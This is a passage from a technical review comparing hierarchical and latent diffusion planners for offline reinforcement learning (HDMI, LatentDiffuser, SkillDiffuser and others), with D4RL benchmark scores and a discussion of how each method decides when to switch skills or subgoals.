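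One diffusion model then generates a sequence of subgoals, using classifier-free guidance towards a high return. A second fills in the states and actions leading to each subgoal, which it holds fixed as Diffuser holds a goal fixed. Consecutive subgoals are always the same number of steps apart. HDMI keeps return guidance but also brings back the kind of learned value function that Decision Diffuser was designed to avoid.

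*Efficient Planning with Latent Diffusion* (Li, 2023) presents LatentDiffuser, which plans with compressed segments of behaviour. An encoder turns each segment of $L$ time steps in a recording into a short list of numbers called a latent action. A diffusion model generates a sequence $z$ of latent actions, and a decoder turns the sequence back into states and actions. Like a skill, a latent action describes how to get from one situation to another, but it also includes the rewards along the way and the expected return afterwards.

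LatentDiffuser has no skill label and doesn't use classifier-free guidance. It aims to sample from

$$\pi^*(z\mid s_1)\;\propto\;\mu(z\mid s_1)\,\exp\Big(\beta\sum_{t=1}^{T}Q(s_t,a_t)\Big)$$

where $\mu$ is the distribution of latent actions in the recordings, $s_1$ is the starting state and $\beta$ sets the strength of the guidance. The Q-function rates the states and actions that the decoder produces from $z$. A user can therefore ask for better behaviour, but not for a particular skill.

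Li compares both planners with Decision Diffuser on D4RL tasks. The table shows average normalised scores.

| Tasks | Decision Diffuser | HDMI | LatentDiffuser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion, nine datasets | 81.8 | 82.6 | 87.5 |
| AntMaze, three datasets | 56.4 | 77.1 | 78.9 |
| Adroit hand, twelve datasets | 43.2 | 44.3 | 54.6 |

HDMI's subgoals help a lot in the mazes but hardly at all elsewhere, probably because a route through a maze has natural intermediate points and steady running doesn't.

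LatentDiffuser's lead over Decision Diffuser on the Adroit hand tasks may come from weak tuning of Decision Diffuser. In Li's results, LatentDiffuser averages 70.2 and Decision Diffuser 55.8 on the eight Adroit datasets with expert or cloned data. Lu and colleagues later tuned Decision Diffuser separately for each of those tasks and reached 71.2.

These scores measure how well each planner completes tasks, not whether it can combine skills from separate datasets. HDMI and LatentDiffuser train on recordings of whole tasks and learn from them which parts follow one another. The gait data doesn't show how one gait follows another, because each demonstration contains only one gait.

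### Who decides when to switch?

| Method | What classifier-free guidance strengthens | What determines a switch |
|---|---|---|
| Decision Diffuser with two gait labels | both skill labels | nothing explicit |
| ANYmal walking and crawling | the return | the user changes the skill label |
| SkillDiffuser | one learned skill | a new choice every eight steps |
| HDMI | the return, when choosing subgoals | a new subgoal at fixed intervals |
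| LatentDiffuser | nothing (it uses learned values) | a new latent action every $L$ steps |

SkillDiffuser is thus the only later method in the table that still applies classifier-free guidance to a skill label. All three planners with a separate level work at fixed intervals, which rarely match the natural length of a sub-task. If opening a drawer takes 11 steps and the planner chooses a skill every eight, it makes its next choice five steps after the drawer opens. Shorter intervals reduce the delay but require more decisions. Li acknowledges that LatentDiffuser's fixed segment length is a limitation and suggests that varying it might improve performance.

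*Simple Hierarchical Planning with Diffusion* reports that Hierarchical Diffuser, which also plans subgoals first, outperformed its baseline by 12.0 per cent on Maze2D and 9.2 per cent on locomotion. In 2025, *Structural Information-based Hierarchical Diffusion for Offline Reinforcement Learning* argued that the usual design, with two levels and one preset time scale, is too inflexible for varied tasks, and proposed a new hierarchy.

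Another approach is to generate a symbolic plan together with the robot's motion. A symbolic plan describes the task as discrete steps, such as "open the drawer" followed by "pick up the mug". *Hybrid Diffusion for Simultaneous Symbolic and Continuous Planning* (2025) trains a planner to do this from demonstrations, and reports better performance on long tasks and more control over the plan, in simulation and on real robots. Because the planner generates the steps and the motion together, it can change steps without waiting for a fixed interval to end. It still learns from demonstrations, so the results don't show that it could put two skills in order if no demonstration had connected them.
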